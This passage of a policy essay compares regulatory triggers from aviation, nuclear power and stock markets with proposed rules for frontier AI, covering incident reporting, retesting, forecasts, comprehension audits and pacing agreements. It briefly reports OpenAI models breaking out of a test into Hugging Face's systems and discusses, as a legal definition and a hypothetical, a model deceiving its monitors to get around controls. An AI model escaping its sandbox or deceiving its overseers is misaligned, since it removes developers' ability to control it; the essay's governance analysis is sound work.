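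This approach is useful because the maker lists the changes it wants permission for, so legislators do not have to list the dangerous ones. Anything missing from the plan needs separate approval. But it works because a diagnostic program has one job, and doctors can eventually establish which patients were ill. A developer of a general-purpose AI model could promise that an update would improve the model's programming, but no short set of tests would show what else had changed. The FDA's rule also concerns the purpose for which the maker sells the program. A maker has no particular reason to look for the tumour-spotting skill, and a general-purpose model's users would be free to use such a skill as soon as they found it.

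### Special conditions and the Boeing 737 MAX

American aviation law has a standing procedure for designs that its drafters did not foresee. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes special conditions when a "novel or unusual design feature" makes its safety standards inadequate. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2026), for example, concerns Textron jets with rechargeable lithium batteries in their emergency lighting. Because the FAA judges novelty against the technology its standards were written for, the rule can cover an unforeseen design without naming it.

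Special conditions also let the FAA learn about a feature before making its requirements part of the ordinary standards. In June 2026, the agency proposed doing this for the special conditions it issues most often, as AVweb's *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates* reports.

All of this depends on someone recognising that a feature is novel, which did not happen in time with the Boeing 737 MAX. The MAX updated an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. It included MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), software that tilted the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, but during flight testing in 2016 it extended the software to low speeds and gave it more power. According to Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design* (2019), the limit on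 how far MCAS could move the stabiliser rose from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, well above the figure in the original safety assessment.

Boeing had rated an unwanted activation of MCAS as a "Major" hazard, which is less serious than "Hazardous" or "Catastrophic". KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, found that because of this rating, Boeing did not have to do two detailed analyses, one of which could have revealed the danger of MCAS's reliance on a single sensor. In its simulator tests for the hazard assessment, Boeing also never let MCAS move the stabilizer the full 2.5 degrees.

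The rating depended on how fast pilots would react. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from NASA, the FAA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reconstructs the calculation. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second. Boeing allowed four seconds for a pilot to notice a fault and respond. In that time the stabiliser would move just over one degree, which Boeing considered manageable. Under the old limit, MCAS would have stopped after about two seconds, before the pilot was expected to respond. Under the new limit, it could keep moving the stabiliser for about nine seconds, and it could start again after the pilot had corrected it.

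On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta repeatedly triggered MCAS, software on the Boeing 737 MAX that automatically pushes the nose down, and the pilots lost control. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar failure on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the expansion of MCAS, but key certification engineers did not, and Boeing did not submit documents describing it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020). The government's inspector general, quoted in The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight, urges further reform*, gave the reason that the FAA relied on the manufacturer to say which changes were significant, and Boeing had not listed MCAS as one of them.

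Boeing had about 1,500 people doing certification work on the FAA's behalf, while the FAA office that supervised them had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers. The Joint Authorities Technical Review accepted that delegation is normal and can be safe with enough supervision. It believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design, although this can't be tested.

The Department of Transportation OIG's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. This is more worrying than if they had ignored it, because better enforcement would not have solved the problem. The process required a judgement about whether a change was "significant", and it left much of that judgement to Boeing, which had the most to lose from a long review. A simpler rule would have worked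 better, requiring a new hazard assessment whenever a control system's power exceeded the figure in the old one. An inspector could have applied it by comparing the new figure, 2.5 degrees, with the old one, 0.6 degrees.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, 21 months after the second crash. The Act requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about flight-control functions that can act without a pilot's command, and it limits what the agency can delegate before checking key assumptions about pilot behavior. These duties cover future systems like MCAS whether or not anyone classifies them as significant.

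The act also told the FAA to reconsider when a changed aircraft should need a new certificate, and this part has gone much more slowly. The FAA set up the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee in April 2024. The committee's *Addendum to Final Report*, dated 8 July 2026, contains 28 recommendations, many about the meaning of terms such as "significant change" and "substantial change". After a group of international regulators objected that its earlier definition of a "product level change" was complex and imprecise, the committee replaced it with a shorter one. It also wants the FAA to take previous design changes into account, so that a manufacturer cannot make a large change in several small steps.

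Aviation engineers still had no settled definition of a significant change more than five years after Congress asked for one, even though they had a century of experience and a fairly clear idea of what an aircraft is for. A law requiring AI developers to report "significant" changes to their models would probably run into the same difficulty, and developers would go through many generations of models in five years.

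### Changing a nuclear plant without asking

Nuclear plant operators also make constant changes, such as replacing pumps, rewriting procedures and installing new control systems. Before the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses a plant, the operator submits a safety analysis report that describes the equipment and analyzes the accidents that could happen. NRC rule 10 CFR 50.59 uses that report as the baseline for later changes.

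Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes, tests, and experiments*, an operator can make a change on its own authority unless the change requires new technical specifications in the licence or meets any of eight criteria. It needs the NRC's approval first if the change would:

1. more than minimally increase the frequency of an accident that the report has evaluated;
2. more than minimally increase the likelihood that important safety equipment malfunctions;
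3. more than minimally increase the consequences of such an accident;
4. more than minimally increase the consequences of such a malfunction;
5. create the possibility of an accident of a different type from any in the report;
6. create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result from any in the report;
7. exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material;
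8. depart from the report's methods for analysing safety.

The fifth and sixth criteria let the rule cover accidents that nobody has named. Suppose a plant has two backup pumps with separate mechanical controls, and its safety report covers the failure of one pump but not both. The operator wants to replace both sets of controls with identical software. A single programming error could then stop both pumps at once, so the operator has to ask the NRC before making the change, even if nobody has listed the possible errors.

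The rule also covers experiments and unusual uses of existing equipment. An operator that wanted to run an unmodified pump outside the limits in the safety report would have to apply the same criteria. If the operator decides that it does not need approval, it must write down why and send the NRC a summary of its changes at least every two years.

This wording took decades to develop. An earlier version, quoted by the NRC (1998), required approval if the probability or consequences of an accident "may be increased". Read literally, that covered even a trivial increase. Operators and NRC staff disagreed about what the rule required, and in 1997 the staff proposed new guidance in *Proposed Regulatory Guidance Related to Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59* (Thompson, 1997). In 1999 the Commission changed the rule to allow minimal increases without approval. It also stopped requiring approval for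 a malfunction with a new cause but a familiar result, such as a valve that sticks because of a software fault instead of a worn spring.

The best-known failure under the revised rule happened at the San Onofre plant in California. Between 2009 and 2011, the operator replaced the plant's steam generators with ones of a different design, after concluding that the replacement as a whole did not need a licence amendment. In January 2012, a tube in one of them leaked a small amount of radioactive material. Inspectors then found unexpected wear in thousands of tubes. Some had been rubbing against one another because the manufacturer's computer model had underestimated how fast steam would flow past them. The operator closed the plant permanently in 2013. The following year, the NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had missed a chance to examine how the operator had applied the rule.

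A full review might not have caught the error, because the NRC's reviewers could have accepted the same calculations. To say whether a change creates a new kind of malfunction, an operator has to predict what the change could do. If the prediction is wrong, an honest answer can be wrong too. This is a serious problem for applying the rule to AI, because developers can predict how their systems will behave much less reliably than nuclear engineers can predict how steam will behave.

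The NRC proposed in July 2026 to give operators more freedom, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). Operators could use risk calculations to show that an increase is no more than minimal, and those with an approved programme for checking their methods could change some of them without asking the NRC first. The risk calculations would help with the four criteria about increases but do little for the two about new possibilities, because they can only include accidents that somebody has thought of. Letting operators change methods would make errors like San Onofre's more important, because the NRC would see fewer of the methods beforehand.

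### The crash of May 2010

Stock exchanges cannot review every trading program that connects to them, and many of the programs are secret, so exchanges rely more on rules about what happens to prices and orders. Those rules expanded considerably after the flash crash of 6 May 2010.

The staffs of the two main American market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published an account that September. At 2:32 p.m., in an already nervous market, an investment company started an automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed traders bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. In one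 14-second period, the high-speed traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, futures prices steadied and then began to recover. Individual shares fell for longer, as automated traders withdrew. In 20 minutes, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from the shares' prices moments earlier. Some shares in large companies sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

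People still disagree about what caused the crash. The futures exchange's owner argued that the big seller accounted for too little of the trading to be responsible. In 2015, American prosecutors charged a trader working from his parents' house in London with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty, but many economists doubt that he could have caused it. The five-second pause would have taken effect whichever program was at fault, because its trigger was a chain of automatic sales that was about to push the price too far.

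Regulators extended this approach to individual shares. They began with five-minute pauses for any large company's shares that moved 10 per cent in five minutes, and from 2013 replaced these with moving price limits. If a large company's shares have averaged $100 over the past five minutes, they can normally trade only between $95 and $105. If the price stays at one of the limits for 15 seconds, the exchange pauses trading for five minutes.

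### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, a trading firm called Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, Knight had written new code for its order router, but a technician copied it to only seven of eight servers. The new code reused a software flag that had once activated an old trading function, and on the eighth server the flag still activated it. The old function was supposed to stop once it had filled an order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted completed trades and had not retested the function, so the server kept sending orders.

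While handling 212 small customer orders, the router made about four million trades in 154 stocks. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the emails were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Engineers then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function on those too.

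The exchanges' price limits helped little. The rules at the time for pausing trading in a single share did not apply in the first 15 minutes of trading, and many of the affected shares did not move far enough to trigger a pause later. Exchanges cancelled trades in only six of the stocks, so Knight bore its losses on the rest.

A limit on Knight's own trading would have worked much better. By the end, the firm had bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold short about $3.15 billion of others. The account that received these trades had an internal limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block an order. At that morning's average rate, Knight passed the limit in about one second. Nobody would have had to know about the eighth server, the reused flag or the missing count for an automatic block to work. The SEC had required brokers to have such controls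 since 2011, and it fined Knight $12 million for breaking the rule.

In 2014, the SEC also adopted Regulation SCI, which sets system-safety rules for exchanges, clearing houses and some large trading platforms. These organizations must test their systems, report material changes to the SEC every quarter, and notify it immediately of serious failures or intrusions, with a written report within 24 hours. The rules use a change trigger for routine reports and an abnormal-output trigger for urgent ones. They do not cover brokers like Knight. In 2023, the SEC proposed extending them to the largest brokers, but it withdrew the proposal two years later.

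### Whether automatic halts help or harm

A trading halt gives people time to find out what is happening and gives buyers time to return. It can also make matters worse, because traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it begins. Economists call this the magnet effect. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Hui Chen and colleagues built a mathematical model in which a market-wide halt lowers prices, increases volatility and makes the market more likely to reach the level at which trading stops.

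In January 2016, China introduced rules that stopped share trading for 15 minutes if the main index rose or fell by 5 per cent, and for the rest of the day at 7 per cent. The market hit both limits on the first trading day of the year. Three days later, it fell 5 per cent within about 15 minutes, then reached 7 per cent within minutes of reopening. The authorities suspended the rules that night. Because the limits were so close together, anyone who still held shares after the first halt could see that a further drop of two percentage points would prevent them from selling until the next day.

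American trading halts have a mixed record. On 24 August 2015, the price limits triggered 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds, mostly funds that hold baskets of shares. With so many pauses, traders could not tell what some baskets were worth, and some funds sold far below the value of their holdings. In March 2020, market-wide halts stopped trading for 15 minutes on four days. A working group of exchanges and other market firms later concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Its members had helped to run the system they were judging, and nobody can know how the market would have behaved without halts. But their conclusion fits the rules' design, because the limits are at 7, 13 and 20 per cent, which leaves plenty of room between the first halt and the next.

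This evidence supports halts that are short, rare and well spaced, though it comes from a few unusual days. It also shows that stopping one part of a connected system can harm another. An AI company that automatically suspended a widely used model might interrupt a hospital's records or another company's security monitoring, so people who depend on the model would need a way to keep working without it.

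### The three triggers compared

Applied to the same events, the triggers catch different things at different times. The last case is hypothetical.

| Event | A change to the system | A departure from the safety case | An abnormal output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing strengthens MCAS | Yes | Yes, because the new limit exceeds the assessed one | Not until MCAS misfires in flight |
| San Onofre installs new steam generators | Yes | Not on the operator's analysis | When the tube leaks |
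| Knight installs new code | Yes | Only if the case says that all servers run the same code | Within seconds, with a working limit |
| Prices collapse in May 2010 | No obvious change | No safety case for the whole market | Yes |
| A user finds a prompt that makes an unchanged AI model much better at hacking | No | Yes, if the case assumes the model lacks that skill and someone reports the discovery | Only if someone uses the skill and a monitor detects it |

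A change trigger does not require good tests, since a company knows when it has altered its own system, but the number of changes is a problem. If an AI developer makes 50 changes a week and each review takes four weeks, 200 changes will be under review at any time. The developer and the regulator would have to separate important changes from routine ones, which aviation had trouble doing. Approving routine changes in advance, as the FDA does, would reduce the number of reviews, but the last case in the table would still not trigger one because the model has not changed.

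A safety-case trigger can cover that situation, but its value depends on the quality of the safety case. If the developer argues that tests show the model cannot hack into a bank, and the tests are weak, nobody may notice when the claim stops being true. It is much better to rely on facts that people can check. For example, a developer might justify a risky experiment on the grounds that the model has no route to the internet. If the model then reaches an outside computer, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face, it has departed from the safety case, whatever its score on a hacking test. The regulator would also have to reject vague safety cases, because if a company promises only to "manage risks appropriately", nobody can ever show that it broke the promise.

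Abnormal-output triggers depend least on understanding the system, and they are the only ones that can act within seconds. For an AI agent, the output might be the number of files it deletes, the computing power it buys or the outside systems it contacts. A company can limit these without knowing what the model can do. But someone has to know what normal output looks like, and some dangerous outputs look normal. For example, advice on growing a pathogen may be no longer than a harmless answer and may arrive at the same speed.

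The exchanges could cancel the penny trades of May 2010 afterwards, but nobody can undo a plane crash or recall stolen model weights. When harm can't be undone, the limit has to take effect before the action, as Knight's $2 million limit should have done. For instance, a company could block any unusually large transfer of data out of its network until a person approved it, whether a thief, a careless employee or the model itself had started it.

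## Duties that do not name a capability

Knight Capital's $2 million limit would have worked whatever was wrong with its servers, had the firm connected it. Legislators can write AI rules the same way, with duties that begin on a set date, when someone starts using a model, or when a result surprises its developer. Much existing law already takes this form. California, New York and Illinois mainly require large developers to publish safety plans and report problems. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this as the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. Coverage under these laws still depends on compute and revenue, but most of the duties apply whether or not anyone predicted what a model can do.

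### Reporting incidents and surprising results

Under AGORA's copy of California's SB 53, a frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours from when the developer has good reason to believe one has happened, according to the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). If somebody is in imminent danger, both states require developers to warn the appropriate authority within 24 hours.

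The two laws define a critical safety incident in the same four ways:

1. Somebody steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and death or injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm. The laws define such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
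4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

Only the fourth can apply before anyone is hurt. Both legislatures wrote that incident reports would help the government if "advanced capabilities emerge" in frontier models. But an ability that emerges in a test and harms nobody is not an incident under either law.

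Even the Hugging Face breach might not have to be reported. Nobody died, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion, so California could probably require a report only under the fourth definition. OpenAI's test was meant to bring out hacking skill, not escape, so the exception for tests might not apply. But OpenAI could argue that its models broke through a barrier without deceiving anyone.

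The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. Its code of practice, which companies can sign to help show they comply, sets deadlines by type of harm. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. The Hugging Face breach fits this list much better, but a surprising test score still does not fit.

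New York could close this gap without a new statute, because the office that will administer the RAISE Act may consider additional reporting requirements. It could require developers to report any test result far from what they expected.

Reporting duties fail mainly because the developer has to notice the problem first. In the Hugging Face case, a 72-hour deadline would not have started until OpenAI connected the breach to its own models, days after the victim had contained it. California and New York will also accept reports from the public, which would help when the victim knows more than the developer.

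### Models that only the company uses

California and New York require a developer to publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model. Deploying means making the model available to outsiders, unless the access is mainly for development or evaluation. A company can therefore use a model internally for months without publishing a report on it.

California and New York both require large developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Developers must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of those risks every three months. California lets a developer set a different reasonable schedule, but in New York the state office must agree to it.

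Neither state requires the developer to finish an assessment before internal use begins. The framework must describe how the developer reviews its assessments when deciding to use a model "extensively" internally, but neither law defines that word. Signatories to the EU's code are expected to assess risks throughout development, though it is unclear how far the Act applies to a model that the developer never intends to sell.

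A stricter law could require an assessment before staff first use a model for real work, or before they let it change the company's code or start training runs. Access records would show when each of these uses began. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) mentions another proposal, a compulsory delay before a developer may use a new model for AI research.

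A delay sets a company back most when the new model is much better. By waiting 30 days, the company loses about six days of progress at its old pace if the model would make research 20 per cent faster, and 30 days if it would double the pace. Companies are therefore most tempted to start early with the models that most need checking, and they could do so by calling real work an evaluation. An inspector would have to look at what happened to the output. If the model's code ended up in the company's products or its next training run, the company was using the model.

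### Testing again on a schedule

People keep finding ways to make a model do more after its release, so a rule can require new tests on fixed dates, after major changes, or both.

California and New York require a new public report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" version of a model. But each developer sets out in its own framework when a modification is substantial, which is close to the arrangement that failed with the 737 MAX. The EU's code is stronger because signatories must update the risk reports on their most capable models at least every six months, and sooner if something materially undermines their argument that the risks are acceptable. New tools, further training or more computation during use can have that effect.

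Set dates for retesting will become more important if models start learning continuously from their work. Today's models are mostly fixed after training, partly because learning new tasks tends to make them worse at old ones. A model that changed a little every day might never have a "major" change, so only a set date would trigger a new test. Goemans and colleagues point out that such a model could drift from safe to unsafe behaviour, by accident or because a user fed it bad data.

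Six months between tests may be too long. If the length of tasks that the best models can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow 2.8 times between six-monthly tests, compared with 1.2 times between monthly ones. Full tests can take weeks, so a sensible schedule might combine a short monthly test with a full one whenever the short test shows a jump. But if the monthly test is weak, it could produce a long record of falsely reassuring results. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers work with one another, outside testers and governments to improve their tools for bringing out a model's abilities.

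### Forecasts that trigger a review

Under a forecast-and-review rule, the developer would give the regulator a predicted range for the model's score on each of several tests before training. If a score came out above its range, the developer could not widen access to the model, inside or outside the company, until reviewers had examined it.

The EU's code calls for signatories to estimate when they will have a model that passes the highest risk level their models have reached so far, and to justify the estimate. But a company that passes that level a year early does not have to pause merely because its estimate was wrong. No American state requires such an estimate.

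A regulator can discourage developers from filing very wide ranges by setting a penalty equal to the width of the range plus 20 times the distance by which the result falls outside it. For a range that should contain the result 90 per cent of the time, a developer gets the lowest average penalty by reporting the range it believes. Suppose it is 90 per cent confident that the result will fall between 40 and 60. If its beliefs follow a bell curve and are accurate, reporting that range has an average penalty of about 25, compared with about 85 for a padded range of 10 to 95.

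The penalty for poor scores also has to matter to the developer. If it were only a warning letter, a developer might accept poor scores to avoid a costly review. Testing developers with bad records more often would be a better deterrent.

With too many tests, nearly every model would go to review. A well-calibrated 90 per cent range leaves a 5 per cent chance of a result above it, so with 50 independent tests the chance of at least one such result is 92 per cent. Results on related tests tend to rise together, which lowers this figure, but the regulator would still do better to choose about five serious tests and ask for ranges with only a 2 per cent chance of a result above them. The chance of a false alarm would then be about 10 per cent.

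With a short list, an unexpected capability is more likely to go untested. The developer could also keep its results within the forecast range by testing half-heartedly, so somebody else would have to check the testing.

### Licences and resident inspectors

A licensing duty begins when a company wants to build or run a frontier model. New York's law bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating such a model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This resembles a licence, but the statement covers owners, addresses and contacts, and the developer doesn't have to show that its model is safe. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day, while a company just large enough to be covered takes in about $1.4 million a day.

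If legislators make a licence conditional on a model being "safe", they leave the licensing office to define the word. Conditions about security, record-keeping and access for inspectors would be easier to apply.

Inspectors based at the company could follow work that never reaches the public. Brakel (2026) wrote in *We must pressure AI companies* that in September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had proposed on-site inspectors. A draft bill in the House of Representatives would instead require audits of four leading companies twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). An auditor who comes every six months could miss a model that the company trained, used and replaced between visits.

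Resident inspectors can also become too friendly with the people they watch, particularly if they hope to work for the company later. Rotating them and paying them from public funds would help. Finding enough inspectors may be harder, since the people best able to judge frontier research can earn far more doing that research.

### Checking whether staff understand the research

An inspector learns little from a researcher who does not know what the company's AI agents have done. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." They also found that people in leading open-source AI projects were adding more code but writing fewer review comments per line.

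One proposal is for comprehension audits, in which researchers explain their work to independent experts. The auditors choose a piece of research, such as a finished experiment or a change to how the company trains its models. The people responsible get too little notice to learn it from scratch. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, they explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display material but not to answer questions. No one person has to know everything, as long as someone in the group can explain each important part.

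The auditors would then give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. After a fail, the company would have to pause every release that depends on the work, including releases for internal use, until the team shows that it understands the work. A unit that failed repeatedly would lose its right to release anything. Individual researchers would not face discipline, because people afraid of losing their jobs would have more reason to bluff.

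No existing AI law requires a test of whether an AI company's researchers understand their own experiments. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire independent auditors every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*), but those auditors will check compliance with the statute. The EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the systems can and cannot do, but it does not require a test of the researchers' understanding.

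Random audits are good at finding a widespread loss of understanding. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99 per cent chance of catching at least one. If 5 per cent would fail, the company needs 90 audits for the same chance. But if only one project in 1,000 is badly understood, and that is the dangerous one, 90 random audits have a 9 per cent chance of including it.

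Bodkin and colleagues do not expect staff to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour, since nobody in the industry can do that reliably. A team could therefore pass the audit while its model had a skill nobody suspected. The audit would be more useful after an unexpected gain, because a team that knows what it changed is more likely to work out why the model improved.

### Liability and insurance

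Liability depends on harm, so legislators do not have to name the capability that caused it. The RAISE Act gives private citizens no right to sue over violations, but it leaves other legal duties in place, so people could still sue for negligence. A Senate draft would add a federal duty of care for AI companies, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Brakel warned governments against building a "liability shield" for AI companies.

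An unexpected ability complicates a negligence claim, because the developer can argue that it could not have foreseen the harm. Forecasts on file with a regulator would help a court decide whether it could have. Developers would have mixed incentives when forecasting, because a high forecast makes a review less likely but also shows that they expected the ability.

The limit on what a company can pay also weakens its incentive to prevent very large harms. Suppose a company worth $100 billion is considering a release with a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can lose at most $100 billion, so its own expected loss is $1 billion. It has no financial reason to spend more than $1 billion on precautions, even if they would prevent the full $10 billion of expected damage.

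Khanna's bill would require insurance, which would give insurers a reason to ask questions before a model is released. But insurers set prices largely from past claims, and there are few claims involving frontier models. They might exclude the worst disasters or refuse to cover them at any price a company could pay.

### One model, day by day

Suppose that in 2027 a large developer trains a new model. The developer is covered by the laws of California, New York and the EU, and has signed the EU's code. It forecasts that the model will complete 15 to 35 per cent of a set of hacking tasks. Training ends on day 0, a few quick tests look normal, and staff start using the model the next day. On day 61, testers with better tools find that the model completes 60 per cent of the tasks and could have done so from the start.

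| Day | What happens | Duties in existing law | Duties under possible new rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| −120 | Training begins | Compute notice to the EU within two weeks of the estimate; disclosure statement already on file in New York | File the forecast |
| 1 | Staff start using the model | Follow the company's own framework | Full assessment first, or no use for AI research until day 31 |
| 30 | Ordinary work | None | First monthly test |
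| 60 | A three-monthly summary is due | Summarise internal-use assessments for both states | Second monthly test |
| 61 | Testers discover the skill | Apply the company's own hacking threshold, if it has one | Stop widening access and notify the regulator within 72 hours |
| 75 | Ordinary work resumes if reviewers agree | None | Reviewers decide after two weeks |
| 90 | The company releases the model | Public reports in both states; risk report to the EU | Show that any conditions from the review are in place |
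| 150 | The next summary is due | Include any new assessment of internal use | Continue monthly tests |

None of the three laws requires the company to tell a government about the result on day 61. The summary on day 60 comes a day too early to include it, and the next is not due until day 150. Officials might first read about the skill when the company releases the model.

The hacking skill alone would still not require a report, but the company would have to file one if it discovered on day 61 that the model had been deceiving its monitors during ordinary work and that this materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. New York would require the report by day 64 and California by day 76.

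A good assessment before internal use would have helped most, because it could have found the skill on day 1. The forecast rule would have limited the damage only after day 61, when the model had already been writing the company's code for two months. The monthly tests might have found the skill on day 30, but only if the testers had used better tools than on day 0. A resident inspector could have asked on day 1 why the company had run only quick tests. Liability would apply only if the model later hurt somebody.

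### The American restrictions of summer 2026

An official with enough discretion could have restricted the model on day 61 without any of these rules, if somebody had told her about it. The United States tried something like this on 12 June 2026, when the government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals inside or outside the country from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic shut off both models for all customers to make sure it complied, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported.

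The government gave Anthropic no specific details of its concern, according to Malay Mail's *US bans foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review.

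The government did not publish the order or its legal basis either. Just Security thought the basis was most likely a 2018 export control law, which lets the department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence. Officials had often used such letters for sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. The Harvard Law Review questioned whether the law covered this case, because the letter targeted the models themselves and it was doubtful that giving customers access to a model counted as exporting it.

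Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary responsible for export controls, defended the decision in Congress. Asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, he answered, "It wasn't based on a phone call." According to S&P Global, he said that officials had evaluated the risks of spreading the model and that a federal AI testing centre makes the government's assessments.

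The order was quick, but because it was secret, other developers could not learn which weakness to fix. Discretion can also discourage developers from reporting flaws, because those that do may lose their product for weeks.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a more limited power in an essay published earlier that month. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) quotes his proposal to let the government block a model if outside assessment showed unacceptable risks. The power would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. He also wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The law professor Alan Rozenshtein doubted that Amodei had in mind a "standardless export letter" sent while Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court.

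Amodei's list names kinds of harm rather than levels of ability, so it could cover a hacking skill nobody had predicted. The Senate draft would also let the federal government block unsafe models. Either version would be fairer if an emergency order took effect immediately but lapsed after, say, 30 days unless officials published their reasons and an independent body agreed. The June restrictions would have ended before that deadline, so a good law should require at least a short public explanation even when officials lift an order early.

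### Proposals to slow down together

Stopping one company's model does little about a danger that comes from the whole industry's pace. A company that slows down alone may also lose its lead to a less careful rival. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that slowing the technology would "likely be a good thing" if it could work. It said that several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, and that each would need to be able to check that the others had stopped (quoted in Goldstein, 2026, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*).

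More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a related statement, "Pacing the Frontier", in July. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Nolan reports that they wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They did not yet ask any company to slow down. The number of signatories from rival companies is good evidence of worry inside the industry, but the statement does not commit their employers to anything.

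The sponsors of the three state laws wanted faster action. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) asked the companies to negotiate a pacing agreement immediately and let outsiders verify it. They expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

On 21 September, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission called for compulsory testing before release and shared reporting of serious incidents. Their statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), also asks UN members to explore an international institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Such thresholds could be fairly rough, because a false alarm would only lead to an unnecessary meeting. But neither the United States nor China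 was among the original signatories, so the countries that matter most might not attend.

Verification is the hardest part of any such agreement. Anthropic acknowledged that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos", and that a company that continued training in secret could take the lead. Earlier arms control systems took decades to build. Goldstein adds that Anthropic's report never mentions China, and that a pause would be infeasible without monitoring the chip supply.

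Counting chips would not be enough either. An inspector cannot tell from a busy data centre's electricity use whether it is answering customers' questions or running thousands of research agents. She would need to know what the chips are computing, and companies and governments have strong reasons to keep that secret. Brakel wants countries to invest in hardware that could verify what chips are computing, to prepare for an agreement between the United States and China.

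### Whether rivals would hold back

An agreement also needs terms for ending the pause. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes a working group that tried to write them in October 2026, at an event held by the safety organisation FAR.AI. The group listed conditions for starting recursive self-improvement. Some members wanted better cybersecurity first, and others wanted a deep understanding of how to align advanced AI. Another condition was that the AI must not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks the members disagreed because they were imagining very different outcomes.

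He then analyses the decision as a game between two players, who could be companies or countries. Starting brings a player a benefit of 1. It also causes expected damage *r* to both players. If both start, the damage may add up to 2*r*. Alternatively, both may face one shared danger, so that a second start adds nothing. The table gives one player's result:

| | Damage adds up, rival starts | Damage adds up, rival waits | Shared danger, rival starts | Shared danger, rival waits |
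|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 − 2*r* | 1 − *r* | 1 − *r* | 1 − *r* |
| Wait | −*r* | 0 | −*r* | 0 |

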